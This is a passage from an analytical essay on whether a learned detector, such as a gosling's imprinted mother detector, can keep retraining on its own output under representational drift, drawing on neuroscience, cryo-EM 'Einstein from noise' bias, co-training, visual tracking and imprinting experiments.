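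How much a limit of a few months matters depends on what the detector is for. It might be enough for a gosling, particularly if the imprinting mechanism switches off as the bird grows up. Rule and O'Leary similarly suggest that a few months may be adequate for brains in general if an animal can occasionally reinforce the association through its behaviour. That reinforcement would supply the ground truth that the simulated readout lacks.

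### Memories that exchange their neurons

Models of memory come closer to the gosling's situation, because a mother is a single thing that is either there or not, while a position on a track is continuous. In the standard account, a memory is an assembly, a fixed group of strongly interconnected neurons that tend to become active together. In *Drifting Assemblies for Persistent Memory*, Kalle Kossio, Goedeke and colleagues (2020) propose instead that assemblies gradually exchange neurons, through random activity or spontaneous changes in connections, until none of the original members is left. The exchange is gradual enough for Hebbian-type plasticity and homeostasis to keep each assembly connected to the right inputs and outputs.

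Assemblies give a detector help that the toy model lacks. Rule and O'Leary describe them as reactivating in an all-or-nothing way. If most of the old members become active, their connections activate the new members too, so the detector receives the complete current pattern and can learn its new parts. A weak or partial match can therefore become a strong one before it reaches the detector. The same mechanism could complete the wrong pattern if another goose activated enough of the mother's assembly.

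*Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics* found similar drift in a network whose connections change according to the relative timing of spikes. With a low learning rate, the assemblies kept their members. With a higher rate, every neuron in an assembly was eventually replaced, but an observer could still identify the assembly by comparing its members over short intervals, though not over a long one.

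Delamare, Zaki and colleagues (2024), in *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability*, added a detector to such a memory. They simulated a network of 50 neurons over four days. On the first day, a stimulus creates an ensemble, or assembly. On each later day, a different group of neurons becomes more excitable. When the network reactivates the memory, these neurons join the ensemble and gradually replace earlier members.

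An output neuron reads the network through Hebbian connections. Its homeostatic term, which is simpler than Rule and O'Leary's, slows learning as the sum of the weights approaches 1 and stops it when the sum reaches 1. All weights also decay constantly, which always leaves some room for new ones. The weights shifted from old members to new ones from day to day, and the output neuron kept responding to the memory. But the readout got worse as the drift became faster.

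This result directly demonstrates a detector following a drifting code, but the test was fairly easy. Delamare and colleagues measured quality by comparing the output neuron's firing with its firing after its weights were randomly shuffled. A neuron can pass that test by responding to whichever neurons are currently active, and the network in the main experiment held only one memory. A further experiment with two memories is more informative, because each of two output neurons followed its own ensemble as it drifted and didn't respond to the other ensemble. However, the researchers gave each output neuron extra current on the first day, while its own memory was active, to get it started. This was a brief period of supervised learning, much like the critical period in Byrnes's account of imprinting.

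### What has to be true for this to work

The code needs enough neurons carrying the same information that the unchanged ones can keep the detector right while it learns about the changed ones. With only one or two informative neurons, a change in one would leave no unchanged majority to learn from. The code also has to change only a little between retrainings. And it has to preserve which things it represents as similar and which as different. In Rule and O'Leary's simulations, positions that were easy to tell apart at the start remain so, however much the neurons change. If the gosling's brain started to encode its mother and another goose more alike, retraining the detector would not undo that.

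The detector also has to be exposed regularly to the full range of things it might respond to. At every update, Rule and O'Leary's readout samples every position on the track, including its own preferred one. Real experience has gaps, and homeostasis makes them more dangerous. If the toy model's mother stays away, homeostasis keeps lowering the threshold until, at about 1.43, noise alone sets off the detector as often as she used to. Every update then trains the detector on noise. Rule and O'Leary note a related limit for their internal models, which need occasional rehearsal or replay of past activity to correct errors before drift becomes too large. A gosling that could replay memories of its mother might get through an absence this way, provided the replay stayed accurate.

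Finally, the detector has to be correct at the start. Hebbian homeostasis preserves whatever the readout already responds to, so a detector that initially responded to the wrong thing would keep tracking it.

The studies show that these mechanisms can work in simulated networks, and most of their ingredients are known to exist in brains, but the studies don't show that brains combine them in this way. Rule and O'Leary say that experiments still have to confirm a central feature of their rule, the control of learning speed by homeostatic error. Hebbian plasticity may also cause some of the drift that it is supposed to help the detector follow. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes theories in which drift comes from noisy Hebbian learning, or from the interaction between random changes in connections and the Hebbian plasticity that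 compensates for them. If so, the same kind of learning changes both the code and the detector, and speeding it up to help the detector could also make the code drift faster.

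## The case that the rule turns noise into a target

While its mother is away, a gosling's detector can retrain only on noise or on another animal. If it retrains on noise, it makes the mistake that structural biologists call "Einstein from noise". Their research on this mistake is detailed enough to show which parts of Byrnes's worry are right.

### A portrait made of noise

Researchers use cryo-electron microscopy to work out the shape of a molecule from many images of separate copies. The noise in each image is usually more than ten times as strong as the signal, so they have to average many images. They first rotate and shift each image to line it up with the others, often by matching it to a reference image of what they expect to see.

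*Quantification of Model Bias Underlying the Phenomenon of "Einstein from Noise"* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that demonstrates this danger. Nikolaus Grigorieff's group generated 1,000 images of pure noise, aligned each one to a picture of Einstein's face, and averaged them. The result was a blurred Einstein. The alignment had positioned each image so that its random light and dark spots best fitted the face, and averaging kept that fit while removing the rest of the noise.

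Wang and colleagues then studied a version that is closer to what a detector does, because it selects images instead of aligning them. They generated two million noise images of 120 × 120 pixels and averaged the 800 that most resembled the portrait. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no resemblance, the best single image had a correlation of only 0.039 with the portrait. The average of the 800 had a correlation of 0.650. If we keep the best m of n images with p pixels each, the correlation is approximately

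√(2γ / (1 + 2γ)), where γ = (m/p) ln(n/m)

This approximation holds when all three numbers are large, m is a small share of n, and p is much larger than (ln n)². Here it gives 0.68, and a more exact version in the same paper gives 0.65. Keeping more images strengthens the illusion as long as they are still a small share of the total, and adding pixels weakens it.

The problem became a public dispute in 2013, after Youdong Mao, Joseph Sodroski and others published a three-dimensional structure of an HIV protein in PNAS. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) recounts that the main question was whether the images contained the molecule at all or were pure noise. Richard Henderson, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the method, used the Einstein from noise example in the same journal to warn against blindly fitting data to a model. Marin van Heel published a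 critique titled "Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise", and Mao's group replied in defence of the structure. A plausible final structure could not settle the dispute, because fitting noise to a model can also produce one.

### What the theorems prove

Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory analyse the version with alignment. They assume that every pixel contains independent Gaussian noise, and that alignment only shifts images, so that pixels leaving one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Their results concern the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The phases largely determine the edges and contours we see.

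As the number of noise images M grows, the phases of the average converge to those of the portrait, and their mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The magnitudes converge to positive values that may differ from the portrait's, so the average looks like Einstein but isn't an exact copy. If the number of pixels d also goes to infinity, the average becomes a copy in everything but overall strength, provided that no single wave dominates the portrait and the portrait doesn't closely resemble shifted versions of itself. Under these conditions, the squared phase error of a wave with magnitude |X| is about 1/(4|X|²M log d), so the portrait's strongest waves emerge first. For a much wider range of noise, Balanov and colleagues could prove only that the average correlates positively with the portrait.

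The effect can occur without alignment or even a confidence threshold. In *Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models*, Balanov, Bendory and Huleihel (2024) took portraits of 12 mathematicians and two million noise images. They assigned each noise image to the portrait it most resembled and averaged each group, and the 12 averages resembled the 12 portraits. They proved that with unlimited noise images and portraits of equal overall strength, each average correlates positively with its own portrait, and more strongly than with any other. The bias tends to be stronger when the portraits are less alike. A brain that had detectors for several geese and always retrained the best match would have the same bias. But the proof covers only one round of assigning and averaging, while the 95% rule retrains the detector repeatedly.

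### The mother detector without a mother

The mother detector has more in common with particle picking, an earlier step in cryo-electron microscopy. Software compares a template with every patch of a large image and keeps the patches that score above a threshold. *Structure from Noise* (Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory, 2025) proves that if the image contains only white noise, which has no preferred direction, the averages recovered from the selected patches converge to the templates, apart from a scale factor, as the number of patches and then the threshold go to infinity.

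We can do the same calculation for the toy detector, which has 100 neurons and a threshold of 3.29. Suppose that the mother never appears. The scores then follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the average of the scores that exceed a threshold t is

φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t))

where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t and 1 − Φ(t) is the area under it beyond t. At 3.29 this is 0.00178 / 0.00050, or about 3.55. The detector doesn't select for anything in the other 99 directions, so activity there averages out to zero. On average, then, the inputs that set off the detector look like a slightly faint mother who is exactly where the template points.

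A single false trigger is a poor likeness, because its noise in the other 99 directions has a length of about 10. If we average M false triggers, that length falls to about √(99/M), and the cosine of the angle between the average and the template is

3.55 / √(3.55² + 99/M)

| Number of false triggers averaged | Cosine with the template | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 70° |
| 10 | 0.75 | 42° |
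| 100 | 0.96 | 16° |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 5° |

Collecting the 1,000 false triggers in the last row would take about two million inputs. If a detector compared its template with them, the two would match almost perfectly, even though no mother was ever present.

A stricter threshold makes false triggers rarer, but each one resembles the template more. At the threshold for 99% confidence, 3.70, about one in 9,000 inputs causes a false trigger instead of one in 2,000, and the average score of a false trigger is 3.94. Balanov and colleagues found the same effect in their simulations, where averages of pure noise looked more like the templates as the threshold rose.

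### Why white noise leaves the template where it is

Retraining on these false triggers doesn't change the template's direction on average, because the average false trigger lies along the template. White noise is equally strong in every direction, so the detector fires on noise about once in 2,000 inputs wherever its template points. The pessimistic position's central claim, that every false trigger makes the next one more likely, is therefore wrong for white noise.

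The harm comes from the mother's representation moving while the template stays put. Suppose she is away for 6,000 inputs and her representation drifts by 0.01° per input, turning 60° in total. In the same period the detector fires for noise about three times, and each firing turns the template slightly in a random direction. With η = 0.01, the template ends up only about 2.5° from where it started. This is self-confirmation, because every firing seems to be evidence that the template is right even as it falls 60° out of date.

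The small random turns add up. After k false triggers, the expected cosine between the template and its starting position is about e^(−0.00031k) for η = 0.01. It falls to 0.5 (60°) after about 2,200 false triggers, or 4.5 million inputs. With η = 0.1, this takes only about 23 false triggers, or 45,000 inputs. This random walk can carry the template away from the mother even if her representation isn't drifting, but it doesn't move the template toward any particular target.

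The same two effects occur when researchers repeat the Einstein experiment, using each result as the template for the next round. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2025), in *Expectation-Maximization for Low-SNR Multi-Reference Alignment*, analysed this for a common algorithm that weights every alignment by its probability. With unlimited noise images, the phases stay at their starting values while the magnitudes slowly shrink. After T rounds, a wave that started with magnitude |X| has magnitude |X|/√(1 + 2T|X|²). With a finite number of images, the phases also drift.

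The toy rule's template doesn't fade this way, because the rule rescales it to length 4 after every update. Rescaling keeps the detector working, but it also prevents the shrinkage that would have been a sign that the mother was missing.

### What it takes for noise to capture the detector

Byrnes's "weird patterns in noise" can become the detector's lasting target only if the noise contains patterns that recur. White noise has none, but the noise in a brain could easily have some, for instance if certain neurons tend to fluctuate together.

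Balanov and colleagues extended their theorem to correlated Gaussian noise of this kind. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, which measures how strongly each pair of activities varies together, the average false trigger for a template x points along Σx instead of x. Retraining therefore tilts the template towards directions in which the noise is strong.

If the toy model's noise has a variance of 2 in one direction, V, and 1 in all others, replacing the template with the average of many false triggers halves the tangent of the template's angle to V. A template with no special relation to V typically starts about 84° away. Over five replacements, the angle falls to 78°, 67°, 50°, 31° and 17°. This repeated multiplication by a matrix, called power iteration, generally converges on the direction of greatest variance.

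The pessimistic claim is right here. As the template approaches V, the detector's firing rate on noise rises from about one in 2,000 inputs to about one in 100, so each false trigger tends to make the next one more likely. The 95% rule would take longer than five rounds because it moves the template in small steps. With η = 0.01 and no mother present, it would need about a third of a million inputs to move the template from 84° to 17°, ignoring the random walk. This is slow, but it is still capture, because the detector ends up with a definite target that it keeps finding.

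The detector can also come to track an accidental pattern if something repeats it. After a typical false trigger and one update with η = 0.01, the same pattern would score 3.80 instead of 3.55. About 50 repetitions would bring the template to within 20° of it. Fresh noise in 100 dimensions will almost never repeat a pattern this closely, but a brain that replayed stored inputs could. Such replay might help a gosling through its mother's absence, but if it repeated a false trigger, it would train the gosling on that accidental pattern.

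Balanov and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment where an algorithm reused one finite set of images. The images did contain a picture of Newton, but the algorithm started from a portrait of Einstein. At intermediate noise levels, its estimate first approached Newton and then got worse with further rounds. The researchers call this the "Ghost of Newton" and attribute it to the difference between a finite sample and unlimited data.

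### When the referent is sometimes there

The calculations so far leave out the mother. When the template is accurate, the updates from her appearances far outweigh those from noise. Even with the correlated noise just described, if the mother is 84° from V, the template settles less than 1° away from her, apart from the usual jitter. A noise pattern that was much stronger or more like the mother would pull harder on the template.

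With a perfect template, noise triggers the detector more often than the mother does only if she appears less than about once in 1,500 inputs. The pessimistic case therefore applies mainly when she is absent for a long time, or when drift is so fast that the detector has already lost her. A gosling can reduce the risk by following its mother, which keeps her in view, but following the wrong goose would keep that goose in view just as well.

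The microscopy experiments are less reassuring, because the bias remained even when real signals were present. Balanov and colleagues simulated noisy images that each contained 200 copies of an enzyme, then picked particles using a template of an unrelated structure, a ribosome. They got about 350 picks per image, which means many of the picks were noise. Some averages of the picks looked like the enzyme and others like the ribosome. The three-dimensional reconstruction was a hybrid of the two, and its correlation with the true structure was 0.59, compared with 0.69 when they used the correct template.

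They also tested Topaz, a neural network that learns to pick particles from examples. When they trained it on ribosomes and applied it to enzyme images, the reconstruction again had ribosome-like features, and its correlation with the enzyme was only 0.08, compared with 0.24 after training on the enzyme. The bias is therefore not limited to simple templates. However, these detectors started with the wrong target and did not retrain on their own picks. The experiments show how strongly a mistaken detector shapes its evidence, but not whether retraining would make an accurate one mistaken.

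### Safeguards that need no ground truth

A high threshold is the most obvious safeguard, and the 95% rule already has one. It makes false triggers rarer but, as we saw, more convincing. Balanov and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by statistical methods that limit the expected share of false picks. These methods need a good model of the noise, which a detector without ground truth might have trouble getting. It could measure the noise when the mother cannot be visible, such as when the gosling's eyes are shut, but the noise might be different when they are open.

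If the noise level is known, the average score over many firings is a better guide than each score separately. In the toy model, firings for the mother average 4.40 when the template is accurate, while firings for noise average 3.55. If the template is 60° away from her, her average falls to 3.76. A modest number of firings would be enough to show that the detector had been responding to noise. Wang and colleagues propose a similar test for a set of images, which checks whether the average of the best matches resembles the reference more than it could if the images were pure noise.

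*High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan, Henderson and colleagues, 2013) describes a check that replaces the fine detail in the images with noise to measure how much apparent detail the processing creates by itself. A brain could in principle run a similar check by feeding its detector artificial noise. Such checks can distinguish the mother from noise, but not from a second goose that matches the template equally well, because firings for that goose would also average 4.40.

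Held-out data are a real test only if something other than the detector chooses them. Microscopists divide their images into two halves, process each half separately, and compare the results. When Balanov and colleagues did this with pure noise, the halves agreed well if template matching or Topaz had picked the patches, and hardly at all if the patches were random. The same would happen with the gosling. If we split 1,000 false triggers into two sets of 500, the averages of the two sets have a cosine of about 0.985 with each other, because one template selected both.

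Another option is to avoid selection altogether. Balanov and colleagues point to methods that reconstruct a molecule directly from whole images without picking particles, which in principle removes the selection bias. The equivalent in the toy model is to average all inputs without using the detector. Noise averages to zero, so this average points towards the mother, with a length of 0.4 because she is there a tenth of the time. After 10,000 inputs, the cosine between the average and her representation is about 0.97.

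This requires her representation to stay nearly still for 10,000 inputs. A drift of 0.01° per input would turn it by 100° over that period. She must also be the only thing in the gosling's world that recurs. If a second goose appears just as often, the plain average points halfway between them. A more sophisticated method could separate the two geese, but the gosling still couldn't tell which was its mother from how often each pattern occurs.

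## The case that several cues can check one another

A goose that looks like the mother can capture the toy detector, but that goose may smell or sound different. The reader whose comment prompted the 95% rule thought that learning its mother's calls and smell as well as her appearance would help a gosling tell her from other birds and find her when she is out of sight.

The reader suspected that something similar happens in people, who can become attached to objects they associate with a loved one, especially after that person has died. The example also shows a weakness of learning from coincidence, which is that it picks up whatever accompanies the loved one. A gosling might learn the nest's smell as its mother's.

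### How one cue can train another

Co-training is a formal version of this proposal in machine learning. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) considered a learner with a few labelled examples, many unlabelled ones, and two "views" of each. For the gosling, the views would be sight and smell. The theory assumes that either view alone can classify every example correctly, and that the views are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the mother is present, what the gosling sees gives no further information about what it smells.

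Suppose that the sight detector is imperfect, and the gosling uses its firings as pseudo-labels for smell, meaning guesses that it treats as correct answers. Let m be the average smell activity when the mother is present and b the average when she is absent. If a share q of the sight detector's firings are correct, the average smell activity during those firings is qm + (1 − q)b. When the sight detector is silent, the mother is still there in some smaller share r of cases, so the average is rm + (1 − r)b. The difference between the two averages is

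(q − r)(m − b)

This difference points exactly in the direction that separates the mother's smell from the background. Mistakes by the sight detector make the difference smaller without changing its direction, so the gosling needs more examples.

In "Einstein from noise", false triggers resembled the template because they were selected for matching it. Here, by contrast, the sight detector selects moments by their visual noise. If the noise in smell is independent of the visual noise, the smells at those moments average out to the background.

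Blum and Mitchell proved that a first guess only slightly better than chance on one view is enough to learn the other view to any desired accuracy, if the task can be learned from noisy labels. If the pseudo-labels miss a share α of the true cases and wrongly mark a share β of the others, α + β must be below 1. A toy sight detector that lags by 60° misses 90% of the mother's appearances but fires at only 0.05% of other moments, so it could still train a smell detector. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) relaxes the assumption that each view determines the answer with certainty, but its basic result still assumes conditional independence.

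The first guess matters because agreement between the views can't identify the correct labelling on its own. Under Blum and Mitchell's assumptions, the views agree completely on four ways of labelling the examples: the correct one, its exact opposite, "yes" to everything and "no" to everything. The initial bias towards the correct one has to come from another source. For the gosling, that source is imprinting.

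Blum and Mitchell tested co-training by having it recognise course home pages among 1,051 web pages from four universities. One classifier read the words on the page and the other read the words in links to it. They started with 12 labelled pages, and in each of 30 rounds each classifier added the four pages it was most confident about to a shared training set. The error rate of the two combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The page classifier improved much more than the link classifier, whose error rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

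Wang and Zhou (2017) proved in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* that the improvement stops after a number of rounds, as the classifiers' disagreement and error rates settle. They note that without any disagreement, the process degenerates into self-training, because neither classifier can correct the other. They also warn that picking the most confident examples may be no better than picking at random if the confidence is unreliable.

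### When the cues make the same mistakes

Suppose that sight and smell each cause a false trigger at 1% of the moments when the mother is absent. If the errors are independent, both cues are wrong together at only 0.01% of those moments. But if the gosling learned the smell while sight was making mistakes, the smell detector may fire at the same wrong moments, and the figure can stay near 1%. For a false-trigger rate p and a correlation ρ between the errors, the joint rate is

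p² + ρp(1 − p)

The table assumes that the mother is present at 1% of moments and that each cue independently detects her 80% of the time.

| Correlation between false triggers | Both cues wrong together | Share of agreements that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 56% |
| 1 | 1% | 39% |

A correlation of 0.1 makes joint errors eleven times as common. A single cue would be right 45% of the time. If the cues' errors were perfectly correlated, agreement would be a worse guide than a single cue, because requiring both cues would remove genuine firings but no false ones. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025) argues that the more independent the views are, the more likely their agreement is to reflect the true label rather than a shared error.

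A second goose causes this kind of correlation even if she smells nothing like the mother. When the mother is absent, what the gosling sees and what it smells both depend on whether the second goose is there, so the cues are not conditionally independent.

We can test this by giving the toy model a smell detector of the same design and retraining each detector only when the other fires. The second goose's look is still 60° from the mother's, but her smell is 90° from the mother's, so the two smells have nothing in common. If both geese appear equally often, the sight template stays within 1° of the mother and the smell template within about 8°. This is much better than sight alone, which settled halfway between the two geese.

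However, if the second goose appears three times as often, both detectors switch to tracking her. She sets off the sight detector often enough to turn the smell template towards her smell. The smell detector then starts to fire for her, which turns the sight template towards her appearance. Both templates end up within about 3° of her, and the two cues agree almost perfectly on the wrong goose.

A stricter rule, under which the detectors retrain only when both fire at once, prevents this. The second goose then causes fewer than one in a thousand updates at the start, and both templates stay on the mother. But the rule also discards many of her genuine appearances. If both codes drift at the same speed, the fastest drift the pair can follow is just under 0.01° per input, about 40% lower than the 0.016° limit for a single detector (with η = 0.01).

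### A tracker and a detector

The closest engineering test of mutual correction comes from video tracking. *Visual Tracking with Online Multiple Instance Learning*, by Babenko, Yang and Belongie, describes a familiar problem with trackers that update themselves from their own output. A slightly misplaced tracker produces wrongly labelled examples, which make the tracker worse and can cause further drift.

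*P-N Learning* (Kalal, Matas and Mikolajczyk, 2010) combines a tracker and a detector that have different weaknesses, an approach later named Tracking-Learning-Detection (TLD). A user marks an object in one frame, and the system must find it in later frames. The tracker estimates how the object moves from one frame to the next. It can follow the object when its appearance changes, but it loses the object when something hides it. The detector searches the whole frame for appearances it has already learned, so it can find the object again, but at first it can learn only from the marked example and distorted copies of it.

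The system uses two facts about objects to make corrections. An object moves along a continuous path, so if the tracker reliably follows it to a place that the detector rejected, the system adds the image from that place to the detector's positive examples. An object also can't be in two places at once, so the system labels the detector's responses elsewhere as negative. If the detector responds strongly far from the tracker's position, the system restarts the tracker there.

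Both corrections are sometimes wrong. To see when they still help, let FP be the detector's number of false positives and FN its number of misses. The positive corrections fix a share R₊ of the misses, and a share P₊ of these corrections are right. R₋ and P₋ are the same quantities for the negative corrections. After one round, the numbers of errors are

FP′ = (1 − R₋)FP + R₊((1 − P₊)/P₊)FN

FN′ = R₋((1 − P₋)/P₋)FP + (1 − R₊)FN

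In each line, one term counts the errors that remain and the other counts new errors from wrong corrections. The four coefficients form a matrix whose eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain combinations of errors. Both kinds of error shrink to zero if both eigenvalues are below 1. This simplifies to requiring that each kind of correction catch at least some errors and that P₊ + P₋ exceed 1. One kind of correction can therefore be wrong more often than right if the other is accurate enough. This condition has the same form as Blum and Mitchell's, which also requires two error rates to add up to less than 1.

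Kalal and colleagues tested the theory by simulating corrections with a chosen error rate. The detector improved at error rates up to 50% and deteriorated suddenly at 60%. In ten real videos, the eigenvalues were always below 1. In a video of a panda, only 31% of the positive corrections were right, but 96% of the negative ones were, and the detector still improved slightly.

Kalal (2011), in *Tracking Learning Detection*, compared a later version, TLD, with five other trackers on ten videos. He used the F-measure, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of appearances detected and is 1 for a perfect system. TLD averaged 0.81 and the next best tracker 0.22. That tracker used co-training, but both of its classifiers used the same images. Kalal and colleagues had argued that co-training suits object detection poorly because features from one sense may not be independent.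 The comparison can't confirm this explanation, since the systems differed in many other ways.

Kalal also varied how closely the tracked object had to resemble earlier examples before the system learned from it. With a threshold of 0.95, learning never started, and the system found only 3% of the object's appearances on its seventh pass through a video. With 0.80, it found 72%. With 0.70, it reached 79% on the fourth pass but fell back to 65% by the seventh. A threshold can evidently be too strict for learning to start or too loose for the gains to last, though these thresholds measure similarity, so 0.95 is not the same as Byrnes's 95% confidence.

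Gradual errors were harder to catch than sudden ones. When an object slowly turned to show another side, the tracker drifted off it without detecting a failure, and the system learned wrong appearances. The system recovered only when the object turned back to a view it had shown before.

### Cues that drift separately or together

TLD's success doesn't show that cues can correct one another under representational drift. The objects it tracked changed, but its detector encoded images the same way throughout, by comparing the brightness of fixed pairs of points. An image from the first frame therefore remained a valid reference, whereas a gosling's stored pattern would go out of date as its encoding drifted. The stability condition also assumes that P₊ and P₋ stay constant, but cues that learn from each other can become less accurate together.

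In the toy model, a second cue helps greatly if its own code doesn't drift. Suppose the smell template stays accurate and the sight template retrains whenever the smell detector fires. The smell detector catches 76% of the mother's appearances however far the sight template lags, so corrections don't become rarer as the lag grows. With η = 0.01 and no noise in the updates, the sight template can follow a drift of up to 0.044° per input, nearly three times the limit for sight alone. When drift is slow, it can also recover from almost any lag.

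But the advantage disappears if both codes drift at the same speed, even in unrelated directions. Each detector then fires less often just when the other needs more corrections, and the limit falls back to 0.016°. The cues help each other most if they drift at different times, so that one is still accurate while the other catches up.

Whether a brain's cues can check one another probably depends on where the detector reads them. The early codes for sight and smell come from different sense organs and could change separately. But Byrnes's Thought Assessors read a shared world-model, and a change in how that model represents individual geese could alter both cues at once. The maze experiment can't settle this, because it recorded only the parietal cortex. The prosocial assessors the reader had in mind for an AGI seem more vulnerable to such shared changes. Kindness has no sense organ, so any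 two cues for it would probably be abstract concepts in the same world-model.

### When a second cue counts as ground truth

If the gosling learned its mother's smell from sight, smell isn't ground truth, because the smell detector can be no more reliable than sight was during that training. If sight was accurate then and the smell detector has since stopped learning from it, smell can provide an independent check on sight until drift in the smell detector's own code makes it unreliable. If the two keep retraining each other, they form one larger detector that learns from its own confidence.

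A cue that doesn't depend on the detector is better. Kalal and colleagues mention earlier work on detecting human eyes, in which a self-trained detector improved more when its new examples were selected using an independent measure than when they were selected using its own confidence. The rule that an object can't be in two places at once also doesn't depend on the detector, and it stays valid when the code drifts. But the rule applies equally to every goose, so it can't identify the mother.

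Kalal tested a cue of this kind by adding a face detector, trained in advance on other images, to TLD. The system had to follow one character's face through a 22-minute sitcom episode. The share of his appearances that it found rose from 37% to 54%, and the share of its detections that were correct rose from 70% to 75%. The face detector provided outside information about what counts as a face, but to tell whose face it was, the system still relied on the example marked at the start and on what it had since taught itself. Similarly, a gosling with an innate detector for geese could rule out noise but not another goose.

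## The case for an outside signal, or for ceasing to update

The face detector improved the tracking of the sitcom character because the tracker's self-training could not alter the face detector. The most sceptical answer to Byrnes's question generalises from this. If a detector's confidence can't show when the detector has gone wrong, the detector should learn only from an outside signal, and stop learning when there is none. In a 2026 discussion of language models, Byrnes wrote that continual learning will "go off the rails" unless it has a ground truth to learn from, much as he had described the possible failure of the 95% rule. His own designs for brain-like systems either freeze the detector or correct it from outside.

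### Freezing the detector

In the imprinting sketch, the MOMMY assessor learns from an error signal, the difference between its score and the score that the innate circuits supply as correct. After the critical period, the Steering Subsystem always sends an error of zero, which leaves the assessor's connections as they are. If the innate circuits instead kept supplying zero as the correct score, meaning "no mother", the assessor would soon stop recognizing the mother.

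A frozen detector avoids most of the failures in the toy model. It has no jitter, and neither false triggers nor a second goose can move its template, though a second goose can still set it off. But it can't follow drift, so it gradually stops firing. Byrnes suggests that a desire for very familiar geese might then take over. That desire wouldn't fully replace the detector, because it would favour whichever geese the adolescent had spent the most time with. In nature these would often include the mother, but the desire wouldn't single her out.

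### Deferring and overriding

Elsewhere in the same series, Byrnes describes a component that keeps learning throughout life, which he calls a long-term predictor. In his example, an animal benefits from making digestive enzymes before food arrives, so a learned predictor takes input from the world-model and outputs how much to make. The predictor learns by comparing its output with a supervisory signal that arrives a fraction of a second later. An innate switch determines where that signal comes from.

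Most of the time the switch is in "defer-to-predictor mode". The body makes the amount of enzyme that the predictor suggests, and that amount returns to the predictor as the supervisory signal, so the predictor is trained on its own output. As long as the context (the activity that the predictor reads) stays the same, the error is zero and the predictor doesn't change, even if its output is badly wrong.

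In "override mode", innate circuits set the amount of enzyme regardless of the predictor's output. This happens if the animal is eating and has too little enzyme, or if it has been making enzyme for a long time and no food has come. The imposed amount differs from the predicted one, which gives the predictor an error to learn from. After enough experience, upward and downward overrides should balance out.

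Byrnes takes a human example from David Burns's book *Feeling Great*. As a schoolboy, Burns was afraid of heights, and a drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for more than ten minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished. On Byrnes's reading, the fear predictors received the same context throughout and kept confirming their own output. Then an innate circuit overrode them because nothing was happening, and the resulting error retrained them.

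Defer-to-predictor mode resembles the 95% rule but is more cautious. When the detector is 96% confident, the rule retrains it towards 100%, while a predictor in a static context would retrain it towards 96%, leaving it unchanged.

If the context changes without an override, the predictor learns by using its new output as the correct answer for the moment before. This makes sense when the change brings new information, but it doesn't help with drift. If drift weakens the response to an unchanged mother from 0.99 to 0.98, this update lowers the response to the old pattern, and only an override could restore the response to the new one.

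### What an innate circuit can detect

An innate check has a great advantage over anything learned because it doesn't use the learned world-model, so drift in that model can't affect it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes the brainstem's detectors as imperfect heuristics that don't develop along with the animal's understanding of the world. A circuit for venomous spiders, for example, responds to fairly simple patterns of shape and motion, so it will fire for centipedes and harmless spiders and miss a venomous spider that looks odd and sits still.

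The innate circuit also can't detect much. In a later essay, *Social drives 1*, Byrnes compares a big spider in view with one that someone has reason to believe is nearby but can't see. Both are dangerous, but the genome can build a detector only for the first. If the innate circuit alone determined the punishment, people would learn that an unseen spider is harmless, and closing their eyes would make them feel better. Byrnes therefore proposes a learned predictor that feeds into the reward signal. The predictor learns from spiders in view. The thought of a hidden spider activates many of the same concepts, so the predictor fires for that too and produces a real punishment.

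The same applies when a mother goose is behind some reeds. The gosling's learned detector is useful partly because it can respond when the innate circuit has nothing to respond to, so the innate circuit's inactivity can't count as proof that she is absent. Otherwise, training would remove those useful responses. Outside checks of this kind therefore mostly confirm the learned detector's responses, and they come only when the mother is in plain view.

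An innate circuit can also control when the detector learns. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when their brainstem detects a spider. If the predictor learned at once, it would associate the fear with Swift. In his design, the brainstem first forces attention onto what the eyes see, and the predictor learns only while attention is there. During memory and imagination, the predictor still runs but doesn't learn. The 95% rule has no such restriction, so a gosling that vividly imagined its mother would retrain its detector on that image. Byrnes's restriction would prevent this, but it would also stop the gosling from using replayed memories to keep the detector current while its mother was away.

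### Whether chicks stay imprinted

Researchers have tested the idea of a frozen mother detector, mostly on domestic chicks and ducklings. Konrad Lorenz, who made imprinting famous in the 1930s, believed it was irreversible. Bolhuis (1991), in *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting*, separates two versions of this claim. In the strong version, a bird attached to one object will never direct its social behaviour towards another. In the weak version, it may do so, but it won't forget the first.

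Experiments have refuted the strong version, that a chick's first preference is permanent. Salzen and Meyer kept chicks with a coloured ball for three days, after which the chicks preferred it to a ball of another colour. When they swapped the balls for another three days, the preference reversed. Kent got the same result with live hens. After three days with one hen and then three with another, chicks preferred the second. They lost their preference for a familiar hen after only four hours away from her.

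The order of exposure matters more when only one of the objects looks like a bird. Boakes and Panter exposed chicks to a live hen or a toy windmill for two days, then to a moving cup for three. Only the chicks that had started with the windmill became attached to the cup. Bolhuis attributes such results to an innate predisposition to approach things with a head and neck, which works alongside the learned memory. This predisposition is a good candidate for an outside signal, but it is crude. McCabe (2019) notes in *Visual Imprinting in Birds* that inexperienced chicks will also approach a stuffed duck or polecat. The predisposition can favour a hen over a cup, but Kent's chicks still switched from one hen to another.

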